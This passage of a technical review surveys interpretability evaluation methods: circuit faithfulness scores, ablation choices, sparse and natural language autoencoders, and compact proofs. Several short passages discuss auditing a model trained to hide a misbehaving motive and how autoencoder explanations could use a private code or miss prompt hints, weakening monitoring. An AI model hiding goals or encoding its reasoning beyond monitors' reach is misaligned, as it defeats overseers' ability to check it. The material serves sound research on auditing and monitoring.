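If f were 1.3 at every size, CPR would be 1.3 and CMD 0.3, while if f were 0.7 at every size, CPR would be 0.7 and CMD would still be 0.3. CPR therefore favours methods that find whatever helps the model do the task, even when that pushes f above 1. CMD is better suited to questions of faithfulness because it favours methods that match the network.

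On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, random circuits had a CMD of 0.75 and the best method had 0.02. On hard science questions in Llama-3.1-8B, the best method did worse, with a CMD of 0.18. The strongest method overall estimates each connection's effect from gradients. Measuring each effect exactly, by patching, did no better on average. On the indirect object task, exact patching came first for GPT-2 small, but for Qwen-2.5-0.5B it scored 0.49, against 0.01 for the best method. This may be because exact patching is slow, so Mueller and colleagues had to use fewer examples for it. They also point out that effects measured one at a time may not predict the effect of removing many connections together, as the backup heads show.

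*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that CMD penalises methods for correctly identifying strong opposing parts. A method that identifies such a part will include it early, which lowers f and raises CMD. The objection is reasonable for small circuits, which may include an opposing head before the heads it opposes. Leaving such heads out altogether would be worse for understanding how the network works.

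Since nobody knows the true circuit in an ordinary language model, Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to follow a known one. The best method scored 0.81 at distinguishing the circuit's connections from the model's other connections, where 1 is perfect and random guessing scored 0.44. Even the leading methods therefore make mistakes that wouldn't be visible from a low CMD on other models.

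### Bounded scores and an audit of replacement values

CPR has no upper limit. Mueller and colleagues say that they couldn't bound either summary score without losing information, because nobody can anticipate the best and worst values in a realistic network. Li and colleagues, in their study of how symbol counts affect Pythia-410M, accept some loss. Let Δ be the normal shift in the model's preference when the counts change. Their two scores are

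removal = 1 − |shift that remains after ablating the heads| / |Δ|

recovery = 1 − |Δ − shift that patching the heads produces| / |Δ|

Neither score can exceed 1. Patching that produces 130% of the normal shift gets 0.7, the same as patching that produces 70%. The scores can be negative if an intervention leaves a larger mismatch than no intervention would. Because 0.7 can mean either too large or too small a shift, researchers should report the signed figures as well.

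Li and colleagues measure "recovery" by patching the chosen heads while the rest of the network runs normally, so a high value doesn't show that those heads could produce the behaviour alone. This measure is different from the circuit recovery score.

They then repeated the measurements with eight different replacement rules. The table gives the worst result for each ordering of the symbols, for comparison with their thresholds of 0.85 for removal and 0.70 for recovery.

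| Ordering of the symbols | Lowest removal | Lowest recovery |
|---|---|---|
| All Bs first | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| All Cs first | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Alternating | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Random | 0.71 | 0.68 |

No ordering stayed above the removal threshold under every rule, and only two stayed above the recovery threshold, although all the values were well above zero. So the claim that these heads influence the model's preference holds under every rule tested, but whether they account for at least 85% of the effect depends on the rule. These are single estimates from one small model, without confidence intervals, but other researchers could easily copy the procedure.

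Researchers disagree about which replacement value to use. Li and Janson favour fitted constants, Miller and colleagues deny that any value is right for every purpose, and Mueller and colleagues use activations from a matched prompt with a different answer. In the benchmark, circuits found with matched prompts beat those found with averages or fitted constants, but this was to be expected because the benchmark also used matched prompts to score them. Until researchers agree, it seems sensible to run the test with at least two values and base the conclusion on the lower score.

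### What the parts do

None of these tests shows what role a part plays. In the toy network where Y is 1 if either A or B is 1, the circuit {A, B} recovers everything, is complete and is minimal. It would still pass all three tests if someone wrongly described it as "Y is 1 only when A and B are both 1", because the tests compare the circuit with the network and don't use the description. Likewise, the 87% doesn't show whether the name movers copy names. The evidence for that came from other experiments. Wang and colleagues took the network's internal representation of a name, passed it through the part of each name mover that writes to the output, and found the same name among the top five results more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

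Causal scrubbing, a method from Redwood Research, uses the explanation's description of each part to choose replacements for that part's activations. Miller and colleagues give the example of a part that supposedly detects whether a number is even. If that is all it does, replacing its activation on one even number with its activation on another shouldn't change the output. Parts that are irrelevant under the explanation can take their activations from any input. The method makes all these replacements together and measures how much of the behaviour remains.

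The same procedure can test more detailed descriptions. Suppose someone claims that one head in a bracket-checking network records only whether a sequence has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. Scrubbing would replace the head's activation with its activation on another sequence for which the answer is the same. If the network's accuracy falls, the head must also carry other information, perhaps whether a closing bracket ever comes too early. An induction head, which continues repeated text, supposedly finds the previous occurrence of the current word and copies the word that followed it. If so, its activation should be interchangeable with its activation on any text in which the same word followed the previous occurrence.

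Causal scrubbing checks that the output stays the same, whereas swap tests check for a particular change. A part of the network that has no effect on the output will therefore pass causal scrubbing however it is described. Researchers can catch this by also swapping in activations that the description says are *not* equivalent. If the description is right, the output should change.

The full method requires a lot of computation because it treats every path from input to output separately, and the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. Miller and colleagues consider it often intractable and left it out of their experiments. Later methods from the same group dropped the descriptions and tested only whether a path matters, which is partly why most published recovery scores don't test claims about roles.

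### Inputs that the average leaves out

GPT-2 small gets the indirect object wrong in fewer than 1% of sentences, so a circuit can have an excellent average score without explaining any of the network's mistakes. Zhang and colleagues separated the sentences the network gets right from those it gets wrong, and checked how often the hand-built circuit gives the same answer as the network in each group.

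| Replacement value | Recovery | Same answer when the network is right | Same answer when the network is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 96% | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| Another sentence | 64% | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| Fitted constants | 91% | 100% | 10.0% |

There are only two names to choose from, so whenever the circuit fails to reproduce a mistake, it gives the right answer. With averages as the replacement values, it correctly answers about 85% of the sentences that the network gets wrong. The circuit is therefore a good account of how to do the task but a bad one of why the network sometimes fails. The replacement value with the lowest recovery also reproduced the most mistakes, so the usual score ranks the three rows incorrectly for understanding errors.

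One explanation is that the model makes its mistakes by narrow margins, which any small disturbance could reverse. Zhang and colleagues tested this by comparing mistakes with correct answers that had equally narrow margins. The gap between the two shrank on several science-question tasks, but it remained in every configuration on the indirect-object task.

They then searched for the missing parts. On 26,000 new sentences, of which the network got 225 wrong, restoring 63 more head-position pairs raised the share of reproduced mistakes from 14.2% to 75.1%. Agreement on the other sentences fell by only 0.41 percentage points, and random additions of the same size did worse. The original circuit had left out parts that affect the network's answers, and its recovery score had not shown this.

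The test also doesn't show whether the explanation holds for kinds of sentence it didn't include. The circuit relies on noticing which name occurs twice, so Wang and colleagues repeated the other name as well, by inserting a short sentence between the trip to the store and John's gift saying that Mary had a good day. The logit difference fell to about 1.2, and the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with only 0.4% when the extra sentence repeated John instead.

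The explanation led to a correct prediction about unfamiliar sentences, which is good evidence for it and a kind that no ablation score provides. Wang and colleagues admit that somebody could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit. They also found that the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "Mary". This can't happen in the original sentences, so tests of the circuit on those sentences don't cover its behaviour on the new ones.

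To measure how far such results carry over, Li and colleagues took eight heads chosen for one ordering of the symbols and tested them on the other orderings. Recovery ranged from 0.89 to −0.84 depending on the pair of orderings, even though the prompts differed only in the order of the symbols and asked for the same two answer words.

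## Can the explanation rebuild the network's activations?

Researchers can also look for what an explanation leaves out by turning an activation into an explanation, rebuilding the activation from the explanation alone, and measuring the difference. If the two activations are close, the explanation must contain most of the information that distinguishes this activation from others. Researchers don't need to start with an algorithm or a circuit, so they can run the test on any activation in a large model.

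### Two scores for a reconstruction

If h is the original activation, ĥ the rebuilt one and h̄ the average over many inputs, the fraction of variance explained is

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and giving the average activation every time scores 0.

The fraction of variance explained weights each direction by how much it varies, regardless of whether it affects the network's output. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first has a variance of 99 and doesn't affect the output, while the second has a variance of 1 and determines it. A reconstruction that gets the first coordinate right and sets the second to its average explains 99% of the variance but loses all the information that determines the output.

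Loss recovered addresses this by putting the reconstruction back into the network and measuring its loss L, which is higher when it predicts the next word less well:

loss recovered = (L ablated − L with reconstruction) / (L ablated − L normal)

This score depends on how the researcher ablates the activation, which is its weakness. Suppose the normal loss is 3.0 and the reconstruction raises it to 3.3.

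| Ablation | Loss after ablation | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Replace with the average | 4.0 | 70% |
| Replace with zeros | 9.0 | 95% |

The reconstruction is the same in both rows, but it scores higher against zeros because they raise the loss so much that almost any reconstruction would score well. A reconstruction that added twice as much loss, for a total of 3.6, would still score 90% against zeros but only 40% against the average. Researchers should therefore report the added loss (0.3 here) along with the percentage.

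### Replacement models and their errors

Sparse autoencoders rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

h = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + error

Each d is a direction and each f is its strength. Training rewards accurate reconstruction with few active directions, but it doesn't reward directions that people can interpret, so researchers have to work out afterwards what each one stands for. Transcoders do something similar for a computation, using a sparse set of features to predict an MLP's output from its input. Replacing a network's MLPs with transcoders gives a replacement model, and an attribution graph shows which of that model's features contributed to which others on one prompt.

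*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) discusses an example in which Anthropic researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph showed a "Texas" feature becoming active before the answer "Austin". A graph describes the replacement model and applies to the original only as far as the two work alike, so the researchers intervened on the original model. When they replaced the Texas feature with a California one, the model answered "Sacramento". This is much stronger evidence than the graph, although the features still come from the transcoder.

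Adding the error term back makes the replacement model match the original exactly on a given prompt, so the match isn't evidence for the explanation. The error term also has no description, so if much of an answer depends on it, the graph leaves that part unexplained.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that researchers can avoid this error by building circuits from the network's own neurons. They tested the usual objection, that such circuits would be too large to understand, on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, where the model should prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents". Earlier comparisons had used the MLP's output, after a matrix has mixed the neurons. Using the neurons before this step made the circuits about 100 times smaller. With a better estimate of each neuron's effect, about 200 neurons recovered nearly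 all of the preference, and ablating them left almost none of it. These circuits were about as small as those made from sparse autoencoder features.

This removes the approximation error but not the need to describe what each neuron does, and descriptions of single neurons have been unreliable. The recovery score also uses a baseline in which every neuron is set to its average value, so the choice of ablation matters here too.

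### How natural language autoencoders work

Natural language autoencoders use ordinary English in place of a dictionary of directions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced them at Anthropic in May 2026. The method has four steps:

1. The target model reads a text, and the researcher records the activation h at one token, usually about two-thirds of the way through the layers.
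2. The verbaliser, a modified copy of the target model, receives h in its prompt where a word's embedding would normally go. It writes an explanation z, made up of four or five short passages.
3. The reconstructor, another copy that stops at the layer h came from, reads z and produces a rebuilt activation ĥ.
4. Training adjusts both copies to minimise the average of ‖h − ĥ‖², with all activations scaled to length 1.

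The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for explanations that lead to a smaller error.

This objective does not require z to be readable, and some early runs produced garbled text even as the variance explained kept rising. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which read snippets of text and described what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. The verbaliser learned to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries. During reinforcement learning, a penalty kept the verbaliser close to the style of the summaries.

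After the warm start, when the autoencoder had only learned to imitate summaries of the input, it explained about 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations. Further training raised this to between 60% and 80% for three Claude models, so imitating summaries can achieve about half the final score. The summaries' author never saw an activation, so the explanations' way of describing the model's thoughts began as guesswork.

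The two copies could also have developed a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the explanations, reordering their passages and translating them into French. The variance explained fell only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the ordinary meaning of the text.

### False details and mostly true themes

Explanations often contain confabulations, or fluent but false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model extract checkable claims from explanations of Claude Opus 4.6's activations and compare them with the text Opus had been reading. Claims about themes were right more often than claims about names or quotations. One explanation, for a passage about Korean historical records, named a source the passage didn't mention. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an announcement for general readers, describes an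 explanation that attributed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a text that didn't contain it.

False claims were common, and their rate stayed roughly flat during training. Claims that recurred in the explanations of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Anthropic therefore reads explanations for their themes and tries to use other methods to confirm what they suggest.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider the reconstructor only a weak check on individual claims. On average, deleting true claims increased the reconstruction error more than deleting false ones, as expected if the error helps identify false claims. But deleting false claims related to the text also increased the error more than deleting unrelated false ones, and both trends were noisy.

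A false claim can improve a reconstruction. Suppose an activation is (3, 0), where the first number represents Korean history and the second a particular king. From "old official records", the reconstructor produces (1, 0), which has a squared error of 4. Adding the false claim that the text mentions this king gives (3, 1), because texts about him are also about Korean history. The error falls to 1, so training rewards the false claim. Discussing the deletion results, Šekrst and Geld likewise say that the score depends on how close a claim brings the reconstruction to the activation, and that true claims do well because they usually bring it closest.

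Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that training can make the problem worse. They trained autoencoders for three open models and had a language model check each claim in the explanations against the source text. An index combining unsupported claims with writing defects rose as the variance explained rose, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.96. In four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models, the source text contradicted or didn't support 76–93% of the claims. Yet a judge shown only these explanations could pick the text's true continuation from ten options 97–99% of the time.

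In one example, the source gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation correctly identified the text as being about someone's real name, but it gave the wrong names, "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". The percentages probably overstate the errors, because explanations also describe what the model predicts will come next. The judge counted anything the source didn't state or imply as unsupported, even if it was true of the activation.

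Lek and colleagues also identified useful information that training fails to reward. For activations of length 1, the lowest average error that any reconstructor can achieve from an explanation z is

2 − 2‖μ(z)‖

where μ(z) is the average of the activations that z could describe. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. The explanation "east or west" rules out half the options, but east and west average to zero, just as all four directions do. The error therefore stays at 2, and the verbaliser gets no credit for a true and informative statement.

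The alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the explanation and trains it to remove the noise. An explanation can now help by ruling out possibilities, such as north and south. Most claims were still unsupported or contradicted, but their share fell from 84% to 72% for Qwen, from 78% to 61% for Gemma and from 81% to 73% for Apertus, while the explanations carried about the same amount of useful information.

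*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026), coauthored by a contributor to the original method, reports fewer false claims after extensions that include reading activations from several layers and positions. It also tests how well autoencoders reveal hidden knowledge, detect that a hint misled the model and catch silent fabrications. Scores on all the evaluations improved early in training, but longer training made some of them worse. Better reconstruction therefore doesn't reliably show that an explanation has become more useful to an auditor.

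### Editing the explanation

Interventions can test whether the content of an explanation has anything to do with the model's behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the line break, before the model had written the second line, the explanation mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. If Δ is the difference between the two results, the edit to the model's activation was

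h_new = h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength. With a large enough α, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and usually chose "mouse" or "house" instead. The edit succeeded about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, such as one that ended "a mouse in a house of a cat".

This shows that the edited words correspond to a direction that affects the output. It is weaker evidence that the model had been planning to write "rabbit", because adding a "mouse" direction might make "mouse" more likely whatever the model had planned. To address this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a second experiment in which the edit didn't name the new answer. A user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt stated that even numbers earned a reward, and the model usually gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation made odd answers more common than adding a random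 vector did.

They took this as evidence that the explanation captures what the model believes about the reward. Šekrst and Geld object that the model might respond to the edit as it would to a new instruction in its prompt. In that case, the result would show that the state affects the choice, but not that the state is a belief. The behaviour was also fragile, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

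A stricter version of the rhyme test replaces the activation with the one rebuilt from the edited explanation. This had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" in Claude Haiku 3.5, with an autoencoder for the layer where earlier work had located the planning. Steering with the difference between two reconstructions cancels the errors they share, whereas replacing the activation keeps all of them. An explanation can therefore be good enough to steer a model but not to replace its activation.

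### Does the explanation reveal anything beyond the input?

Even an accurate explanation may only repeat what the model has just read. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) defines privileged information as information that someone can get by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting the model. The paper, which first appeared in September 2025, before natural language autoencoders, tests two older methods. Patchscopes inserts an activation into the prompt of a model without special training, while LIT fine-tunes a model to answer questions about activations.

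Activation oracles build on LIT. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, explains how they work. An oracle is a lightly fine-tuned copy of the target model, and its prompt contains a question and a placeholder for the activation. After the oracle's second layer, the residual stream r at the placeholder becomes

r + ‖r‖ · h/‖h‖

Oracles are trained on questions with known answers, such as what a hidden system prompt contained, and their training has no reconstruction step. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could move their own oracles' scores by 10% in either direction. They also warn that an oracle can use the question as a cue to guess a plausible answer.

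Li and colleagues first checked whether the usual tests, which use questions about facts such as a country's currency, require activations. With Llama 3.1 8B, LIT averaged 64% and Patchscopes 38%, but the same model also averaged 64% when it was given only the original text and the question. High scores on these tests are therefore no evidence of privileged information.

They then trained a model to recover the input text from the activations and had another model answer from the recovered text. This method did about as well as LIT on most tasks when it used all the activations from one layer. A verbaliser could therefore reconstruct the input and then answer from its own knowledge, which is the shortcut Barez and colleagues warned about.

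To separate the two models' knowledge, Li and colleagues fine-tuned the target model on biographies of imaginary people. In one version of the data, names gave clues to people's attributes. A second shuffled the attributes, and a third used invented names and attributes. The table shows how often each method gave the right country of origin.

| Biographies | Text and question only | Patchscopes | LIT |
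|---|---|---|---|
| Names give clues | 36% | 17% | 72% |
| Attributes shuffled | 2% | 9% | 3% |
| Everything invented | 0% | 0% | 0% |

LIT's 72% is less impressive given how well it did when the target's activations couldn't contain the answers. In this reverse experiment, the verbaliser had learned the invented facts and the target hadn't, so a faithful method should score zero. LIT still named people's favourite food correctly 45% of the time.

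These results come from models with about 8 billion parameters and don't directly test natural language autoencoders, whose verbalisers are trained on the target model's own activations. But these verbalisers are also full language models, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that the verbalisers could infer things the activation doesn't contain. Three later experiments provide evidence on whether they do.

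In the first test, auditing agents had to find the hidden motive of a Claude model that researchers had trained to misbehave. According to Anthropic, agents with an autoencoder succeeded 12–15% of the time without access to the training data, compared with less than 3% for agents without one. This is useful to an auditor, but the autoencoder's verbaliser began as a copy of the misbehaving model, so the motive it described may have come from its own weights rather than from the activation.

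*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) avoids this problem. The study used verbalisers trained on ordinary models to read versions of those models that had since learned to hint at a secret word without saying it. The explanations named the word at 14–27% of positions, even though the verbalisers had never learned it. However, the hints in the text could have revealed it.

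The strongest evidence against simple text recovery comes from activations that no text produced. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) combines the activations of three words to form analogies, such as "king" minus "man" plus "woman". At the position of the word itself, 80–87% of explanations named the fourth word ("queen" in this example). The share was 91–95% among explanations that mentioned neither the second nor the third word. The explanations clearly drew on information in the combined activation, but the verbaliser may still have used its own knowledge of the words to complete the analogy.

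*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) takes a different approach to hallucinated descriptions. When an activation oracle gives a wrong answer, nobody can tell whether it misread the activation or reasoned badly. The paper's method, AVPO, first recovers a text from the activation without access to the question, and a separate model then answers from that text alone. On activations from Llama 3.1 8B, AVPO scored 59% on questions about the gist and 62% on questions about details, compared with 38% and 47% for an activation oracle.

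People can inspect the recovered text, which makes errors easier to trace. But the method is trained to recover the original input, so a high score doesn't show that it finds privileged information. The model that judged the answers also supplied the training rewards, so part of the gain may come from learning that model's preferences.

### Distinguishing a true account from a close rival

Denamganaï proves that no reconstruction score can guarantee that people will understand an explanation correctly. Suppose the verbaliser writes "copyright" wherever it would have written "trademark", and vice versa, and the reconstructor swaps the words back before reading. Every reconstruction is the same as before, so the score doesn't change, but the explanations now mislead anyone who takes them literally. More generally, any reversible relabelling σ cancels out:

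(reconstructor ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ verbaliser) = reconstructor ∘ verbaliser

The proof shows that false text can score highly, but it doesn't show that training produces such text. Denamganaï cites an experiment by Zhang and Turner that comes closer to showing this. They warm-started an autoencoder on implausible explanations. It explained 0.68 of the variance, compared with 0.70 for a standard autoencoder, but a judge found only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% of the standard one's.

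Denamganaï then tested what a reader can learn from real explanations. Qwen2.5-7B processed 96 conversations from WildChat, a dataset of users' chats with ChatGPT. For each conversation, a language model wrote short true accounts and up to eight rivals to each account, with one or two claims changed. A judge had to pick the true account after reading either the explanation or the conversation itself. The score is the share of rivals that the true account beats. Because the wording alone can give some answers away, Denamganaï also measured a floor by giving the judge evidence from a different conversation, and calculated

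gain = (score − floor) / (1 − floor)

| What the judge read | Score against accounts of other conversations | Score against close rivals | Floor for close rivals | Gain on close rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation | 0.97 | 0.999 | 0.603 | 99.7% |
| The explanation | 0.86 | 0.615 | 0.563 | 12.0% |

The explanations were good enough to identify the conversation but not to check the details of what happened in it. For Gemma-3-12B, the gain on close rivals was higher, at 26%. Replacing the explanation with an activation oracle's answer to a general request gave 19%, and the logit lens gave at most 7%. The near-perfect result for the conversation is partly due to the test's design, because Denamganaï had removed rivals that a model reading the conversation couldn't reject.

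Another experiment tested whether explanations reveal something the conversation doesn't show, namely whether a hint in the prompt changed Qwen's answer to a multiple-choice question. A separate run without the hint showed whether the answer had changed. A linear probe could find this information in the activation, but reading the explanations made judges at most 8% better at telling whether the hint had mattered. The judges also couldn't tell which type of hint the prompt contained, so the explanations apparently didn't mention the hint. This is a serious omission for anyone monitoring a model, though the test covered only one token position and one kind of influence.

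### The whole text and a single sentence

Good reconstruction shows that the explanation as a whole contains enough information for the reconstructor to find roughly the right activation. A score of 0.7 still leaves 30% of the variance unexplained, and it doesn't show whether the network's output depends on the missing part.

Accurate reconstruction is much weaker evidence for any one sentence of the explanation. Šekrst and Geld imagine an explanation that describes a state as active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model's decision to soften bad news. The words alone may be enough to identify the activation, in which case the claim about the decision could be false without affecting the score. The deletion experiments don't help here, because they covered only claims about the input text.

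Researchers can check a sentence about the input by reading the input, but they need a separate intervention to test a sentence about the model's processing. They can rewrite only that sentence, predict how the model's answer should change, and steer the model with the difference between the reconstructions from the original and edited explanations. As a control, they can rewrite an unrelated sentence and steer just as strongly. If both edits change the answer equally often, the experiment doesn't support the sentence being tested.

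## What to do when two tests disagree

Two careful teams can run sensible tests on the same kind of network and publish explanations that contradict each other. This happened with small networks trained to multiply elements of a group, and a third team then worked out why. Lan and colleagues cite this contradiction in calling for auditable research.

### Matrices or cosets

A group is a set of reversible actions in which doing one action and then another always has the same effect as a single action in the set. The six ways to shuffle three objects form a group. Let s swap the first two objects and r move the last object to the front. Doing s and then r turns ABC into BAC and then CBA. Doing r and then s turns ABC into CAB and then ACB, so the order matters. Multiplying two shuffles means finding the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing one and then the other.

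The disputed networks multiply two shuffles of five objects. There are 120 shuffles, so there are 14,400 possible pairs. Each network adds a list of numbers for the left shuffle to a list for the right one, sets negative totals to zero (an operation called ReLU), and uses the results to score all 120 possible answers.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that these networks work with matrices. If three objects sit at the corners of a triangle, every shuffle is a rotation or a reflection, which a 2×2 matrix can describe. A set of matrices that multiply in the same way as the shuffles is called a representation, written ρ. On this account, the network takes three steps:

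1. It looks up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b) for its two inputs.
2. It multiplies them to get ρ(ab), the matrix of the right answer.
3. It scores each candidate c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal) of ρ(ab)ρ(c)⁻¹, which is highest when c is the right answer.

*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) studied the same task with the same architecture and found no evidence of matrix multiplication, except in the trivial case where each matrix is a single number. Its explanation uses cosets instead. In the simplest case, a coset is the set of all shuffles that send a given object to a given position, such as object 1 to position 5. In the paper's example, a neuron's left and right inputs cancel if and only if the product belongs to that coset. If the neuron fires, the product must be outside the coset, and enough neurons of this kind can rule out every wrong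 answer.

Each team had several kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | For matrices | For cosets |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Traces for two representations explain 84.8% of the variance in the scores | The number of cosets that two shuffles share correlates with the same traces |
| Weights | The same two representations account for almost all of the input weights | Over 99% of neurons vary less within the cosets of some subgroup |
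| Ablation | Removing the main part of ρ(ab) from the neurons raises the loss from almost 0 to 7.55 | Removing the neurons that don't fit leaves accuracy unchanged in 126 of 128 networks |
| Other interventions | Replacing neurons with exact matrix entries lowers the loss by 70% | Flipping the sign of one input's numbers lowers accuracy to 0%, but flipping both has no effect |

The three-object case shows why the outputs couldn't settle the matter. The table compares a candidate answer with the right one.

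| How the candidate differs | Trace | Objects in the right place |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't | 2 | 3 |
| Two objects are swapped | 0 | 1 |
| All three are in the wrong place | −1 | 0 |

The number of objects in the right place equals the number of shared cosets, and it is always the trace plus 1. Adding the same number to every score doesn't change the network's probabilities, so the two algorithms give identical outputs.

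The interventions were no better at separating the explanations. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, repeated Stander's interventions on networks that add numbers modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, that group has no subgroups with useful cosets, so the coset explanation can't be true of these networks.

| Intervention | Accuracy, shuffles of five | Accuracy, addition modulo 53 |
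|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the left and right inputs' numbers | 1% | 3.85% |
| Flip the sign of one input's numbers | 0% | 0% |
| Flip both signs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Add noise with an average of +1 | 88% | 49.8% |
| Add noise with an average of −1 | 98% | 83.2% |

Every effect goes in the same direction in both columns. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value lowered the loss in both cases, although Stander and colleagues had presented that drop as something only cosets could explain. The experiment effectively serves as a null baseline, and it shows that the interventions were weak evidence for cosets.

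### What each explanation had missed

Wu and colleagues found gaps in both explanations. The matrix explanation doesn't specify how ReLUs could multiply matrices. The coset explanation specifies where a neuron's inputs cancel but not their other values, and many choices of those values would give a network that performs badly. It also omits a bias term that the networks use.

Their own explanation starts from a small set of points that the matrices only ever move onto one another. For three objects these are the corners of the triangle, and for five they are five evenly spaced points in four dimensions. Each neuron has a pair of these points, b and b′, and all the neurons for one representation share a vector a. For inputs x and y, the neuron adds this to the score of candidate z:

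−b·ρ(z)b′ × ReLU[b·ρ(x)a − a·ρ(y)b′]

The factor before the multiplication sign is lowest for candidates that move b′ to b, so an active neuron penalises them. The ReLU is zero whenever the right answer moves b′ to b, so the neurons penalise only wrong answers.

Both earlier observations follow from this formula. The term b·ρ(x)a is a weighted sum of matrix entries, as Chughtai and colleagues found. It also depends only on which point x moves to b, so it is the same for every shuffle in a coset. The formula adds new information about how the neurons fit together. Every pair of points has one neuron, or several that add up to one neuron.

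The formula also explains why networks learn one of the two four-dimensional representations much more often than the other, which had puzzled Chughtai's team. The smallest set for the more common one has five points and needs 25 neurons, while the other's has ten points and needs 100.

### Compact proofs

Wu and colleagues judged the explanations by a standard from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). A researcher turns an explanation into a program that reads the network's weights and computes a guaranteed lower bound on the network's accuracy. The bound must hold even if the explanation is false, so a bad explanation can only produce a low bound.

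Running the network on every input gives the exact accuracy at the highest cost, and a program that always returns 0% is valid but useless. A good explanation makes it possible to get close to the true accuracy much more cheaply than by checking every input. For the group networks, the proof has four steps:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Find the margin by which its right answer beats every other answer.
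3. Use the weights to calculate the most by which the real network's scores could reduce that margin.
4. Count the inputs for which some margin must remain.

Suppose the right answer leads by 5 in the idealised network. If the real network's differences from it can reduce that lead by at most 3, the real network must give the right answer too. If they could reduce it by up to 6, the proof has to count the input as a failure, even if the real network gets it right.

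The unified explanation saves work at step 2 because its idealised network is so symmetrical that a single run gives the margin for all 14,400 pairs. The table shows the results for 100 networks trained on shuffles of five objects.

| Basis of the proof | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Checking every input | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Cosets | 0% | – |
| Unified explanation, all 100 networks | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
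| Unified explanation, the 55 networks that fit it | 91.7% | – |

Wu and colleagues couldn't get a useful bound from the matrix explanation either. The average bound from their own explanation, 50.4%, is misleading because the bound was close to 100% for about half the networks and 0% for most of the others. When they inspected the failures, they found 45 networks that didn't match their explanation. In some, the vector a varied between neurons, and in others some pairs of points were missing. Their explanation therefore covers only about half of the networks, though all of the networks had the properties both earlier teams had described.

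A tight bound is strong evidence for an explanation, but a bound of 0% is only weak evidence against one. The coset observations are true, and a better proof might have derived a tighter bound from them. Wu and colleagues think a failed causal intervention is strong evidence against an explanation, while a successful one may support several rival explanations equally well.

Compact proofs also let researchers pick the best of several results without inflating it, which most scores don't. Wu and colleagues tried several versions of their explanation on each network and kept the best bound, but every bound is true whichever version produced it. However, the compute counted for a proof leaves out the time spent finding the explanation, and the guarantee covers only accuracy. Similar proofs about the networks' loss, which also depends on how confident the networks are, gave no meaningful bounds.

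### Why the proofs are hard to scale

The original experiments of Gross and colleagues used 151 small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers. The networks pay far more attention to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. Checking every input took about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations and showed that their average accuracy was 99.92%. A proof that used part of the explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy and took 2²⁵ operations, about four million times fewer. A proof that used more of the explanation took only 2²¹ operations but guaranteed only 70% accuracy.

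The guarantee falls because a proof must assume the worst about anything the explanation leaves out. Gross and colleagues call this pessimal ablation. It is the opposite of Li and Janson's optimal ablation, which chooses the replacement that does the least damage. The worst case also grows quickly as errors pass from one part of a network to the next. If a layer can magnify a difference by at most K, the error bound after layer ℓ is

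ε(ℓ) = K · ε(ℓ−1) + new error at layer ℓ

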